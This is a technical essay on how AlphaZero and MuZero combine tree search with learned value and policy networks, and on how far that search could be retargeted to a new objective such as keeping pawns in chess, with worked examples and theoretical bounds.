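# AlphaZero and MuZero: how far can explicit search over learned value functions be given new objectives?

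## How AlphaZero and MuZero choose a move, and the question they raise

AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Both learn from games they play themselves, not from human games. Both combine a neural network, which learns to judge positions and suggest moves, with a tree search, which programmers wrote in ordinary code and which explores possible continuations before each move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours of training. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero at the same three games, although its search had no copy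 of the rules, and set a new record for average score across 57 Atari video games.

AlphaZero and MuZero descend from AlphaGo. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict human moves from 30 million recorded positions, improved it through self-play, and trained another network to predict the winner. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games, merged the two networks into one, and dropped rollouts, the fast playouts to the end of the game that had given AlphaGo a second estimate of each position. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero used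 the same method without the features specific to Go. It no longer exploited the symmetry of the board, and it learned to predict the expected result instead of the chance of winning, so that draws could count. The final 2018 paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), reports 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against the champion chess program Stockfish. MuZero (2019) then replaced the rules inside the search with a network.

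### The game tree and the two estimates

The division into a searching part and a judging part is old. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces it to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, also had it. The search explores a game tree. The current position is the root, every legal move is a branch, and every reply branches from there until the games end. Given enough time, a computer could solve any such game by working backwards from the finished positions, but the trees for chess and Go are too large for this. A game with b legal moves per position and a length of d moves has roughly b^d sequences of moves. The AlphaGo paper puts b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, and at about 250 and 150 for Go, which gives about 10^123 sequences in chess and 10^360 in Go.

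So a program has to cut the tree down. It can cut the depth, by stopping early and estimating how the game would have gone from there, and it can cut the breadth, by trying only a few of the legal moves. AlphaZero's network supplies an estimate for each purpose:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position and θ stands for the network's parameters, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. The value network outputs v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. The policy prior, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each move. It is called a "prior" because it is computed before any search. In AlphaZero, v and p are outputs of one network with shared layers, but it helps to name them separately because they do different jobs.

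### One simulation

The search is a Monte Carlo tree search, a name left over from older programs that judged positions by playing random games from them. Each AlphaZero simulation descends once from the root and adds one position to the tree. The search budget is the number of simulations allowed per move, which was 800 during AlphaZero's training.

For every move a from every position s in the tree, the program keeps a visit count N(s,a), a mean value Q(s,a) and the prior P(s,a). A simulation starts with selection. From the root downwards, the program takes whichever move has the highest value of

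Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

The symbols are:

- Q(s,a), the average of the values that earlier simulations brought back after taking move a, from the viewpoint of the player to move in s; it is 0 for an untried move
- P(s,a), the policy prior's probability for the move
- N(s,a), the number of simulations that have taken a from s
- N(s), the sum of those counts over all moves from s
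- c, a constant that sets how much exploration counts against the results so far

The part after the plus sign is a bonus for exploration. It is large for moves that the prior favours, and it shrinks each time a simulation takes the move. Because √N(s) grows with every visit to the position, the bonus for a move that is not being tried gradually rises. The prior therefore mostly determines which moves the search tries early on, and the averages mostly determine them later. The value of c rises slightly with the number of visits. Schrittwieser and colleagues give it as 1.25 + log((N(s) + 19,653)/19,652), and for board games MuZero shares these settings with AlphaZero. Over a search of 800 simulations, c rises from 1.25 to about 1.29, so it can be treated as fixed for board games.

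Selection ends when the descent reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program then expands the tree by adding the position, running the network on it once, and storing p as the priors of its moves, with all counts and averages at zero. The same run also gives the evaluation, v. If the game is over at that position, AlphaZero uses the true result from the rules instead of the network's output.

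In the last step, backup, the program goes back up the path, adds one to N for each move on it, and updates each Q with the new value. Since v is the value for the player to move, and the players alternate, its sign has to flip from one level to the next, which the published equations leave implicit.

When the search budget runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits at the root. This may differ from the move with the highest Q, whose average might be high because of a single inflated evaluation. Q averages the evaluations of all positions explored below a move, whereas conventional chess programs compute a minimax value, which assumes that each side always picks its best option and is therefore determined by a single leaf. In the long run, the average approaches the minimax value because selection sends a growing share of visits to the best replies.

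### Four simulations by hand

This example uses AlphaZero's arithmetic with invented values. A position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them priors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and gives the position a value of 0.1, which is slightly good for the player to move. The constant c is 1. On the first descent N(s) is 0, so every bonus is 0 and the moves tie. We assume the program breaks ties in favour of the highest prior.

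| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Path taken | Value for the root player | Averages afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | −0.2 | Q(A) = −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | B | +0.3 | Q(B) = +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.14 | B, then the likeliest reply | −0.5 | Q(B) = −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.17 | A, then the likeliest reply | +0.4 | Q(A) = +0.1 |

In the first simulation, the network rates the position after A at +0.2 for the opponent, who is to move, so its value for the root player is −0.2. In the second, A scores −0.2 + 0.5 · 1/2 = 0.05 and B, still untried, scores 0 + 0.4 · 1/1 = 0.4. The program therefore follows B, and the network rates the resulting position at 0.3 for the root player. B also has the higher score in the third simulation. Because the position after B is already in the tree, the search continues to the opponent's most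 probable reply, where the network's rating is −0.5 for the root player. This lowers B's average from 0.3 to −0.1, so the fourth simulation returns to A, where searching one move deeper gives a good result for the root player.

After four simulations, A and B have two visits each and C has none. In a fifth, A would score 0.43, B 0.17 and C 0.20, so the search would visit A again, bringing the counts to 3, 2 and 0.

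Every value in the table came from the network. The search decided where to ask for a value and how to combine the answers.

### The training loop

AlphaZero starts with random parameters, so its priors and values are random at first. It plays games against itself, running a search of 800 simulations for every move. During self-play, it chooses moves in proportion to their visit counts and mixes random noise into the priors at the root so that any legal move has a chance of a visit. At the end of a game, the rules determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The program stores each position with z, from the perspective of the player to move, and π, the share of the search's visits that each move received.

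Training then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the gap between the predicted and the actual result. The second is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when the prior p equals the visit shares π. The last term, with a small constant λ, keeps the parameters from growing large.

In the example above, the visit shares after five simulations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the priors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The cross-entropy is 0.78, and it would be 0.67 if the prior matched the shares, so training shifts the prior a little towards A and away from C. If the player to move goes on to lose the game, z is −1. The predicted value was 0.1, so the squared error is 1.21, and training lowers the predicted value of this position.

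The loop improves play because the search usually picks better moves than the prior that guided it. A network trained to imitate the search therefore improves, and so does the next search, which starts from the improved network. Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based search*, describe this as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between estimating how well the current way of playing does and using the estimates to play better. Training for chess took a lot of computing. DeepMind ran 700,000 training steps on batches of 4,096 positions, with 44 million games of self-play, in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

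### What MuZero changes

AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game throughout the tree. They determine which position follows from a move, which moves are legal, and when a game has ended and who has won. For a board game a programmer can write this down. For a video game, or most things outside games, there may be no such program to call. MuZero learns a substitute, a learned model made of three functions:

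- the representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t), turns what the program has observed so far (board positions or screen images) into a hidden state, which is just an array of numbers
- the dynamics function, (r^k, s^k) = g(s^(k−1), a^k), takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a predicted immediate reward and the next hidden state
- the prediction function, (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k), returns a policy prior and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a position

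The superscript k counts imagined steps from the present. The search runs almost as before, except that the nodes of the tree are now hidden states, and each expansion calls g and f once. In settings with intermediate rewards, such as Atari games, the backup adds the predicted rewards along the path to the value at its end, discounting later amounts. MuZero can query the environment for the legal moves at the root, but not deeper in the tree. The search also doesn't recognise the end of a game, so a descent can continue past a checkmate. Training teaches the network to keep predicting the same value from then on. MuZero's tree therefore contains only predicted outcomes, whereas AlphaZero's includes the true result whenever a descent reaches the end of a game.

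To train the three functions, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes the observations at its start with h, and feeds in the next five actions played. At each step, the loss compares the predicted policy with the search's visit shares at that point in the game, the predicted reward with the real one, and the predicted value with a target that differs between board games and Atari. In board games the target is the final result, and Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out the reward term because there are no rewards before the end. In Atari the target is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards, plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that.

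This loss doesn't require a hidden state to resemble a board. The network need not reconstruct the position or keep track of the pieces, as long as it predicts reward, value and policy accurately. A model that gets rewards and values right, whatever else it gets wrong, is usually called value equivalent. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) added a loss term that trained MuZero to predict its observations as well. The model became slightly more accurate, but the agent's behaviour stayed much the same. Leaving other information out of the model therefore seems to do little harm to MuZero's play at the game it was trained on.

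### The question

Under one of several competing definitions, an optimizer is a search that can take a new objective and pursue it. AlphaZero appears to qualify. Its search code is short and readable, and neither the selection rule nor the backup step refers to checkmate or territory. Both do arithmetic on whatever values come from lower in the search tree.

But the values and priors both come from a network that learned one objective. DeepMind used the same algorithm and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, yet trained a separate instance for each. Suppose someone wants a chess program that tries to finish with as many pawns as possible, win or lose. Rewriting the line of code that scores finished games would take a minute, but a search of 800 simulations from the opening position will hardly ever reach a finished game. At nearly every leaf, it will still use the network's estimate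 of who is going to win.

The search in AlphaZero and MuZero is explicit. Can we give it a new objective and still get competent play, and how much of the network would we have to retrain first?

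## Theory: where the objective enters the search

AlphaZero's programmers wrote its objective in one place, the code that scores a finished game as −1, 0 or +1. Training then built that objective into the networks, where nobody can edit it directly. A new objective takes more work when more parts of the program depend on the old one. This section therefore goes through the program part by part, using the pawn-keeping chess program from the previous section as a test case.

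### Part by part

The selection rule and the backup contain nothing specific to chess, but they do assume that an objective has a certain form. The backup flips the sign of a value at each level, which assumes that the opponent wants the exact opposite. Under the pawn objective, this means an opponent who tries to capture pawns, and an opponent who wants to win will play differently. Untried moves start with a value of 0, which is a draw on AlphaZero's scale but the worst possible result on a scale that counts pawns from 0 to 8. The exploration constant c would also be too small relative to differences of several pawns. A programmer can fix the scale by converting the pawn count to a number between −1 and +1. Atari scores have no fixed range, so Schrittwieser and colleagues made MuZero rescale every average automatically, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far.

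AlphaZero's rules for moving the pieces and ending the game don't depend on the objective. For example, a knight would move the same way if the aim were to capture pawns. The rules also score the finished position. That score is the objective, and it is the easiest part of the program to replace.

The value network encodes most of the old objective. It estimates the average result of games that continue from a position, which depends both on how the rules score the final position and on how the two players choose their moves. A new value network trained on AlphaZero's 44 million chess training games, with each game relabelled by the number of pawns left at the end and no further self-play, would predict how many pawns survive when both sides play to win. A program that used this network to keep its pawns would avoid exchanges that those players accept, so the estimates would be least reliable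 for the games it actually plays. Correcting them takes further rounds of play and training under the new objective, even if the network predicts several outcomes separately instead of one value. The value network also reflects a convention of the training set-up, because Silver and colleagues cut off chess and shogi games that ran too long and counted them as draws.

The policy prior gives each move a probability, not a value. These probabilities were trained on the visit counts of searches that used the old value network, so the old objective determines which moves the search explores first. For a player whose new objective is to keep its pawns, declining an exchange might be the best move and still have a prior well below 1 percent.

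Less of MuZero can be kept unchanged when the objective changes. AlphaZero applies a new scoring rule immediately wherever its search reaches a finished game, but MuZero has to be retrained first because its tree contains only predicted outcomes. In Atari games, the rewards it predicts along each path also reflect the old objective. Which moves the search treats as legal also depends partly on that objective. Below the root, MuZero relies on the network learning not to predict moves that never occur in its training games (Schrittwieser et al.). A legal move that no earlier version of MuZero played could therefore get the same negligible prior as an illegal one.

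The representation and dynamics functions have no output labelled "objective", but they learned entirely from errors in predicted rewards, values and policies. The theory of value equivalence, discussed below, addresses what information they may have lost as a result.

So the search code and AlphaZero's rules for moving and ending the game don't contain the training objective, but every network contains part of it. An outdated prior and an outdated value network cause different problems, and the effect of an outdated prior has been described precisely.

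### Search as a compromise with the prior

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that AlphaZero's hand-written selection rule approximately solves a standard optimization problem. Take a position with |A| legal moves and N simulations so far, of which n(a) took move a. Counting one extra visit per move, to avoid dividing by zero, the share of visits is

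π̂(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (|A| + N)

Now define a weight

λ = c · √N / (|A| + N)

With these definitions, the selection score from the previous section becomes

Q(a) + λ · P(a) / π̂(a)

This is the same rule in different notation. It gives a move a high score if its average value Q(a) is high, or if its share of the visits is small compared with its prior P(a). Grill and colleagues proved that always taking the highest score pushes the visit shares towards the probabilities y that maximize

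Σ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first term is the average value of a move drawn with probabilities y. The second penalizes differences between y and the prior P. KL(P, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) · log(P(a)/y(a)), which is zero when y equals the prior and grows without limit as y(a) approaches zero for any move with a positive prior. An optimization problem with such a penalty is called regularized.

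The proof treats each simulation as a small step uphill. The move with the highest selection score is the one whose extra visit would increase the whole expression fastest. At the top of the hill the solution is

y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the selection score gives α for every move, so no move has a claim to the next visit. If the values Q stay fixed, no visit share ends up further from the solution than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). In a real search they do not stay fixed. As *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes, later simulations follow different choices further down as the tree grows, so the visit shares follow a moving target.

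The key quantity for a new objective is the penalty's weight, λ. In a position with 35 legal moves and c = 1.25, λ is about 0.10 after 50 simulations, 0.042 after 800 and 0.0044 after 80,000. Once the simulations far outnumber the moves, λ falls roughly as 1/√N, so a hundred times more search makes the penalty about ten times weaker and reduces the influence of an outdated prior.

Grill and colleagues also tested the analysis. If visit shares only approximate the solution, a program that uses the exact solution should gain most when simulations are few. They built such a program from a scaled-down MuZero and trained both versions on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. With 5 simulations per move, the modified program learned faster and reached a much higher score. The two were comparable from about 24 simulations upwards. The modified program's small advantage at 50 simulations came mostly from using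 the exact solution inside the tree, which they attribute to the low visit counts of deeper positions.

N counts the visits to one position, not the whole search budget, which limits how far the influence of an outdated prior fades. A position a few moves deep might get 10 visits out of 800, too few to try each legal move once. At such positions, the search still follows the old prior closely, both for the program's own later moves and for the replies it expects from the opponent.

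### An outdated prior in numbers

How long does a good move with a low prior have to wait? Suppose a position has two moves. The old objective favoured the first, which is worth 0.2 under the new objective. The second is better, but has a small prior p. To isolate the effect of the prior, assume the evaluations already fit the new objective. With c fixed at 1.25, and after N simulations that all took the favoured move, the scores are

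- favoured move: 0.2 + 1.25 · (1 − p) · √N / (1 + N)
- untried move: 0 + 1.25 · p · √N

The search first tries the better move when the second score overtakes the first.

| Prior of the better move | Simulations before its first visit | Time at 80,000 simulations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 0.0002 seconds |
| 0.01 | 431 | 0.005 seconds |
| 0.001 | 27,562 | 0.34 seconds |

The last column uses the search speed that Silver and colleagues report for AlphaZero at chess. For very small priors, dividing the prior by ten multiplies the wait by nearly a hundred. In the real program, c rises slowly, which cuts the longest wait from about 27,500 simulations to about 14,300 and hardly changes the others. With the training budget of 800 simulations, the search would find the better move in the first two cases and miss it in the third. In a match with a minute per move, it would find the better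 move at the root almost immediately in all three cases.

The wait also depends heavily on the favoured move's value. If that value were −0.1 instead of 0.2, an untried move with a prior of 0.001 would get its first visit after about 120 simulations, because its default value of 0 is already higher. An outdated prior therefore does the most damage when the move it favours is still decent under the new objective, because the search then keeps choosing that move for longer.

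A first visit is also not enough to change the move played. In the case with a prior of 0.01, suppose the better move is worth 0.5. Once the search discovers this, it sends every further simulation there. But after 800 simulations the better move has 369 visits and the old favourite has 431, so AlphaZero still plays the old favourite. The better move would overtake it at about 860 simulations. The exact solution of the optimization problem at 800 simulations gives the better move a probability of about 85 percent. Grill and colleagues list this lag among the weaknesses of visit counts.

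Another problem affects retraining. The prior is trained on each move's share of the search's visits, and a move that the search never tried has a share of zero, however good it is. Training would then lower that move's prior further. The random noise added to the root priors during self-play helps counter this.

### Why an outdated value network does not fade

The example assumed correct evaluations, but the formula does not reduce the influence of incorrect ones. As λ shrinks, the search follows Q more closely, whatever Q measures. If the value network still reflects the old objective, a larger search budget can make the search optimize that objective more thoroughly.

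The exception is a descent that reaches the end of the game, where AlphaZero uses the actual result. If a fraction f of the simulations below a move end this way, then

Q = f · (average result under the new objective) + (1 − f) · (average estimate under the old one)

Suppose move A leads to the best result under the new objective, +1, and move B to the worst, −1, while the old network rates positions after B 0.2 higher. If f, the fraction of descents that reach the end of the game, is the same for both moves, A's advantage is 2f − 0.2 · (1 − f), which is positive only when f exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. In an endgame with a few moves left, f may well be that high, but in the opening it is practically zero. Between those stages, the program maximizes a mixture of the two objectives in proportions set by f.

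In principle, the averages approach the minimax value as the search grows. For AlphaZero with a new scoring rule, that limit would be perfect play for the new objective, because the tree would eventually contain every finished game. The full tree for chess is far too large for this, so the guarantee is useful in practice only near the end of a game. MuZero lacks the guarantee even in principle, because unlimited search would converge to the best play according to its learned model and its old predictions.

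### What MuZero's model is allowed to leave out

An engineer could give MuZero a new value network and prior while keeping the learned model. Whether this can work depends on what the model still contains. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) shows how little a model has to contain to serve a single purpose.

Their definition uses the Bellman update, the basic step of most planning methods. Take a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The update replaces v with

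(T v)(s) = average of [ r(s,a) + γ · v(s′) ]

where a is an action drawn from π, r the immediate reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount on later rewards. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if it produces the same update as the environment for every policy and function in those sets. It need not predict the right next state. A wrong next state is fine as long as the average comes out the same.

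Adding policies or functions to the sets can only rule models out. If the policies cover every action and the functions span all possible functions, only the true model is left. But ruling out all the others can take many functions. With |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, Grimm and colleagues prove that the remaining models have at most |S| · (|S| · |A| − m·k) degrees of freedom. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, the models start with 39,600 degrees of freedom. With four policies and ten functions, the bound is still 36,000.

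The paper presents this freedom as an advantage, with good reason. A network of limited size can use its capacity for what matters in planning, and in the experiments value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were small. But what matters in planning depends on the rewards. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a maze. If the only reward is at the exit, the value of a cell is γ^d, where d is its distance from the exit. Suppose a junction leads left to one cell and right to another, both three steps from the exit. With γ at 0.9, both have a value of 0.729. A model that swaps the two cells still predicts every value correctly, and a planner using it finds the exit as well as it would with an accurate map. But if the reward moves to the left-hand cell,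 the planner turns right, because the model predicts that turning right leads to that cell.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) goes further, requiring only that the model and the environment agree on the long-run value of each policy. Even when this holds for every possible policy, many different models usually qualify, and all of them are good enough for optimal planning under the original reward. If some feature of the state never affects the values, the model may give it arbitrary dynamics. In a small grid world called Four Rooms, one of the paper's models predicts diagonal moves, which the grid doesn't allow, yet gives the correct value for every policy.

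In chess, the corresponding feature might be a spare pawn. When White is a queen and a rook ahead, it is expected to win with or without its a-pawn, so a value-equivalent model may lose track of that pawn. A program whose objective is to keep its pawns needs that information. In a level endgame, where one pawn can decide the result, the same model would have to track the pawn.

MuZero's guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Grimm and colleagues show that reducing MuZero's loss reduces an upper bound on the model's error for the policy that generated the training games. Their proof covers a simplified version of MuZero and assumes smoothness. A new objective usually calls for a different policy, and He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that the model's value predictions get worse for policies further from the one that generated the training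 games. MuZero normally avoids this problem because the prior keeps the search near familiar actions, but a search for a new objective needs to try unfamiliar ones. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that losses of this family, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function, even for the original objective.

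All of this establishes only what a model may discard, and there are reasons to expect a trained MuZero to keep more than the minimum. It has to predict the search's move probabilities as well as the values, and Grimm and colleagues suggest in their 2020 paper that MuZero may cover enough policies and functions to come close to what planning in complex environments requires. Letcher and colleagues proved that in a finite world without chance, exact action values for a single generic reward are enough to determine the dynamics. A generic reward gives every next state a different value, so the value of an action reveals where it leads. Chess is finite and has no chance, but its reward is far from generic. Under perfect play every position is worth −1, 0 or +1, so huge numbers of positions share a value. A trained network's estimates are more finely graded, but they aren't guaranteed to distinguish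 every pair of positions.

Training on many objectives leaves less room for omissions in the learned model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that anyone who knows a sufficiently general agent's goals and policy can extract an approximate model of its environment, and that this model becomes more accurate as the agent handles more complex goals. Letcher and colleagues extracted such models in practice. They needed one goal in a deterministic version of Four Rooms, four when random wind was added and 20 when the agent could be teleported. They also trained an agent to move a simulated arm to four target positions, extracted its implied model and trained new policies entirely inside it. Those policies were close to optimal even for goals about the arm's speed, which the original training had never rewarded. MuZero trains on one game with one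 score, so its training lacks this variety of goals.

Engineers can also add to what the model predicts. EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero, penalizes the gap between the predicted next hidden state and the one the network computes from the real next observation. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, this produced the largest gain of EfficientZero's three changes. The penalty ties the dynamics more closely to real observations, but both hidden states come from the same network, so both can omit the same feature.

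*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) describes a more direct method. The model predicts a few named properties of the state, such as the agent's coordinates, and a separate formula computes the reward from those properties alone. A user can set a new goal by replacing the formula, and a tree search can then plan for it without further training. The method works only for objectives that can be computed from the chosen properties, and reliable transfer needs training data that labels those properties correctly. A chess model of this kind could plan for the pawn-keeper's goal if the number of pawns were one of its named properties.

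## Theory: when deeper search corrects errors and when it magnifies them

If AlphaZero is given a new objective but keeps its old value network, the network's estimates will differ from the true values under that objective. Whether deeper search compensates for these errors depends on the game and the kind of error. Under some assumptions, the effect of the errors shrinks exponentially with search depth, but under others, a deeper search is more likely to reach the positions where the network's estimates are most wrong and to choose a move based on them.

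### The lookahead bound

Suppose a program knows the rules exactly and examines every sequence of h moves before it acts. It adds up the rewards along each sequence, multiplying by a discount γ for each step of delay. It then adds the value network's estimate for the final position, discounted in the same way, and plays the first move of the best sequence. Let ε be the network's largest error in any position, measured against the value under perfect play. The program then loses, compared with perfect play, at most

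2 · γ^h · ε / (1 − γ)

The proof has two steps. First, *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) shows that looking h steps ahead is the same as looking one step ahead using estimates obtained by working the network's values backwards through h − 1 steps of the game. Each step backwards multiplies the largest error by at most γ, since the rewards are exact and only the discounted estimate can be wrong. Second, a standard result, restated in *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), shows that one-step lookahead with a largest error of ξ loses at most 2γξ/(1 − γ). Substituting γ^(h−1) · ε for ξ gives the bound. The bound includes a factor of 2 because the network may underrate the best move and overrate a worse one, and a division by 1 − γ because the program can repeat such a mistake at every step.

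With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and an error of 0.1, the bound gives:

| Depth h | Largest loss, γ = 0.9 (best possible total 10) | Largest loss, γ = 0.99 (best possible total 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 18.1 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 12.1 |
| 200 | practically 0 | 2.7 |

The bound does not depend on the source of the error. If a new objective gives rewards along the way, the search counts h steps of them correctly and the old network affects only the rest. A programmer could therefore change the pawn-keeping chess program to deduct an eighth of a point whenever a pawn leaves the board, instead of counting pawns at the end. Even a short search would then take lost pawns into account.

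Ordinary chess and Go have no discount and no rewards before the end of the game. With γ = 1, the formula divides by zero. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) gives a corresponding bound for tasks that last a fixed number of steps, H. If the program computes its values backwards from the end in blocks of h steps, with an error of up to ε per block, it loses at most 2Hε/h. For a game of 80 moves and an error of 0.1 per block, the bound is 16 at depth h = 1 and 1.6 at h = 10. Results between −1 and +1 can't differ by more than 2, so the bound is uninformative until h exceeds 8. It falls only in proportion to 1/h.

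AlphaZero's search also breaks the assumption of full lookahead. With 35 legal moves per position, there are 1,225 sequences of two moves, more than its 800 training simulations could cover. A minute of match play allows about 4.8 million simulations, enough to cover every sequence of four moves but not five. AlphaZero instead follows a few lines much further, and the bound does not cover the lines it skips. Silver and Barreto's condition for guaranteed convergence is that this kind of planning visits every reachable state and action infinitely often. The bound also assumes that the search backs up the value of the best line, but AlphaZero backs up averages. Finally, the bound needs a small worst-case error ε, and a network that is accurate on average may still be badly wrong in rare positions. Opponents have learned to steer strong Go programs into such positions.

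The bound also assumes a fixed network. If the network is retrained for the new objective, the error also depends on how training uses the search. Efroni and colleagues prove that a natural training scheme can move the values away from the optimum. The scheme picks moves with an h-step search, plays m steps, and adds the network's unimproved estimate at the end. One round can multiply the largest error by γ^m + γ^h, which is 1.81 for γ = 0.99 and m = h = 10. They fix this by replacing the unimproved estimate with values from the search tree. AlphaZero avoids the problem by training on final results. MuZero's Atari targets resemble the fix because they end in an estimate from the search.

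### Lookahead as a Newton step

Bertsekas (2022), in *Newton's method for reinforcement learning and model predictive control*, makes a stronger case for correction. The true values solve the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value. Newton's method solves an equation by replacing its curve with the tangent at the current guess and using the tangent's solution as the next guess. For any fixed policy the Bellman equation is a straight line, and the curve for optimal play follows the best of these lines at each point. One-step lookahead picks the policy whose line touches the curve at the network's estimate, so the value of that policy is exactly the result of a Newton step from that estimate. Close to the solution, a Newton step roughly squares the error. Longer lookahead first backs up the estimate through the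 extra steps, so the Newton step starts from a better estimate.

*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) illustrates this with a one-dimensional control problem, to which we add numbers. An object is at distance x from a target. At each step, a controller shifts it by u and incurs a cost of x² + u². The total future cost is K · x² for some number K, and the lowest achievable K is 1.618.

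| Estimate of K | K achieved with one-step lookahead | K achieved with two-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.667 | 1.619 |
| 1 | 1.667 | 1.619 |
| 0.1 | 5.810 | 1.650 |
| 0 | infinite | 1.667 |

An estimate of 3 is off by 1.38, but one step of lookahead still comes within 0.05 of the optimum. With an estimate of 0, the one-step controller does nothing, and adding a second step of lookahead corrects this.

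Suppose the same example is given a new objective in which the penalty on distance is ten times as large, so the controller now minimises 10x² + u², but it keeps the old value function, with K = 1.618. The new optimum is 10.92. One-step lookahead achieves 12.16, about 11 percent worse, and two-step lookahead is optimal to two decimal places. Bertsekas makes the general point that when the parameters of a problem change, lookahead is still a Newton step, now towards the solution of the new problem. On this account, performance depends mainly on the search and less on training, which would make retargeting easy.

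The argument carries over poorly to chess. The controller incurs its new cost at every step, so even a shallow search takes the change into account. In chess, the new objective changes only the result at the end of the game, so a search that stops earlier only backs up the old value estimates. The curve is also no longer the minimum of a set of straight lines, because an opponent chooses every second move. Bertsekas describes the fast convergence as plausible under appropriate conditions and notes that the part about stability may have no meaning in games. A Newton step also requires a true minimum over all actions, so it fails if the policy prior keeps the search from considering the best one.

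### Why maximizing favours overestimates

Suppose that a position has 30 moves of equal value and that the network's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 30 estimates will on average be about 0.2 too high, although no individual estimate is biased. If a program could choose every move itself, two steps of full lookahead would give it 900 estimates to choose from, and the highest would be about 0.32 too high. An opponent who picks the lowest estimates pushes the result down.

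An overestimate that applies equally to every move does no harm. Problems arise when the estimates for some moves are noisier than for others. Suppose a familiar move is 0.2 better than each of the other 29, and the network estimates its value exactly. If the errors on the others have a standard deviation of 0.1, at least one of them looks better than the familiar move 49 percent of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.2, this happens 99 percent of the time.

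Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, analysed this effect after finding that exact lookahead often lowered the scores of trained Atari agents. In their model, estimates have a standard deviation of σ₁ after the action the agent would normally take and a larger one, σ₂, after any other. With A actions and a depth of h, the unfamiliar actions gain an unfair advantage of about

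γ^h · [ √(2 · log A) · (σ₂√h − σ₁√(h−1)) − (σ₂ − σ₁)/2 ]

For 18 actions, σ₁ = 0.1, σ₂ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the advantage is 0.38 at depth 2, 1.0 at depth 50 and 0.45 at depth 200. It grows at first because the search has more estimates to choose from, then shrinks because discounting reduces the weight of every estimate. Without discounting, it would keep growing. The model is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the errors are independent and that the rewards along the way are uninformative.

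Their remedy is to subtract the expected advantage from every unfamiliar action. This works well for the original objective, where the familiar action is usually right. Under a new objective, the best action is often unfamiliar, so the correction would penalize it.

AlphaZero's averaging reduces this overestimation. If 25 evaluations with independent errors lie below each move, the standard deviation of the average falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and the best of 30 equal moves looks only 0.04 too good. But the evaluations come from one network applied to similar positions, so their errors are correlated. If half of the variance is common to all positions below a move, the standard deviation never falls below 0.07 and the best move still looks at least 0.14 too good, however large the search budget. *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent* (2026), which uses tree search to operate software, likewise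 splits the error of an average into sampling error, which shrinks with more visits, and the bias of the learned value model, which must be controlled separately. Averaging also helps less in a long search, because the average approaches the minimax value.

The amount of noise also depends on what the network estimates. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) measured errors inside tree search and found that they varied more for networks that rate actions than for networks that rate positions, the kind AlphaZero and MuZero use.

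### Games in which deeper search plays worse

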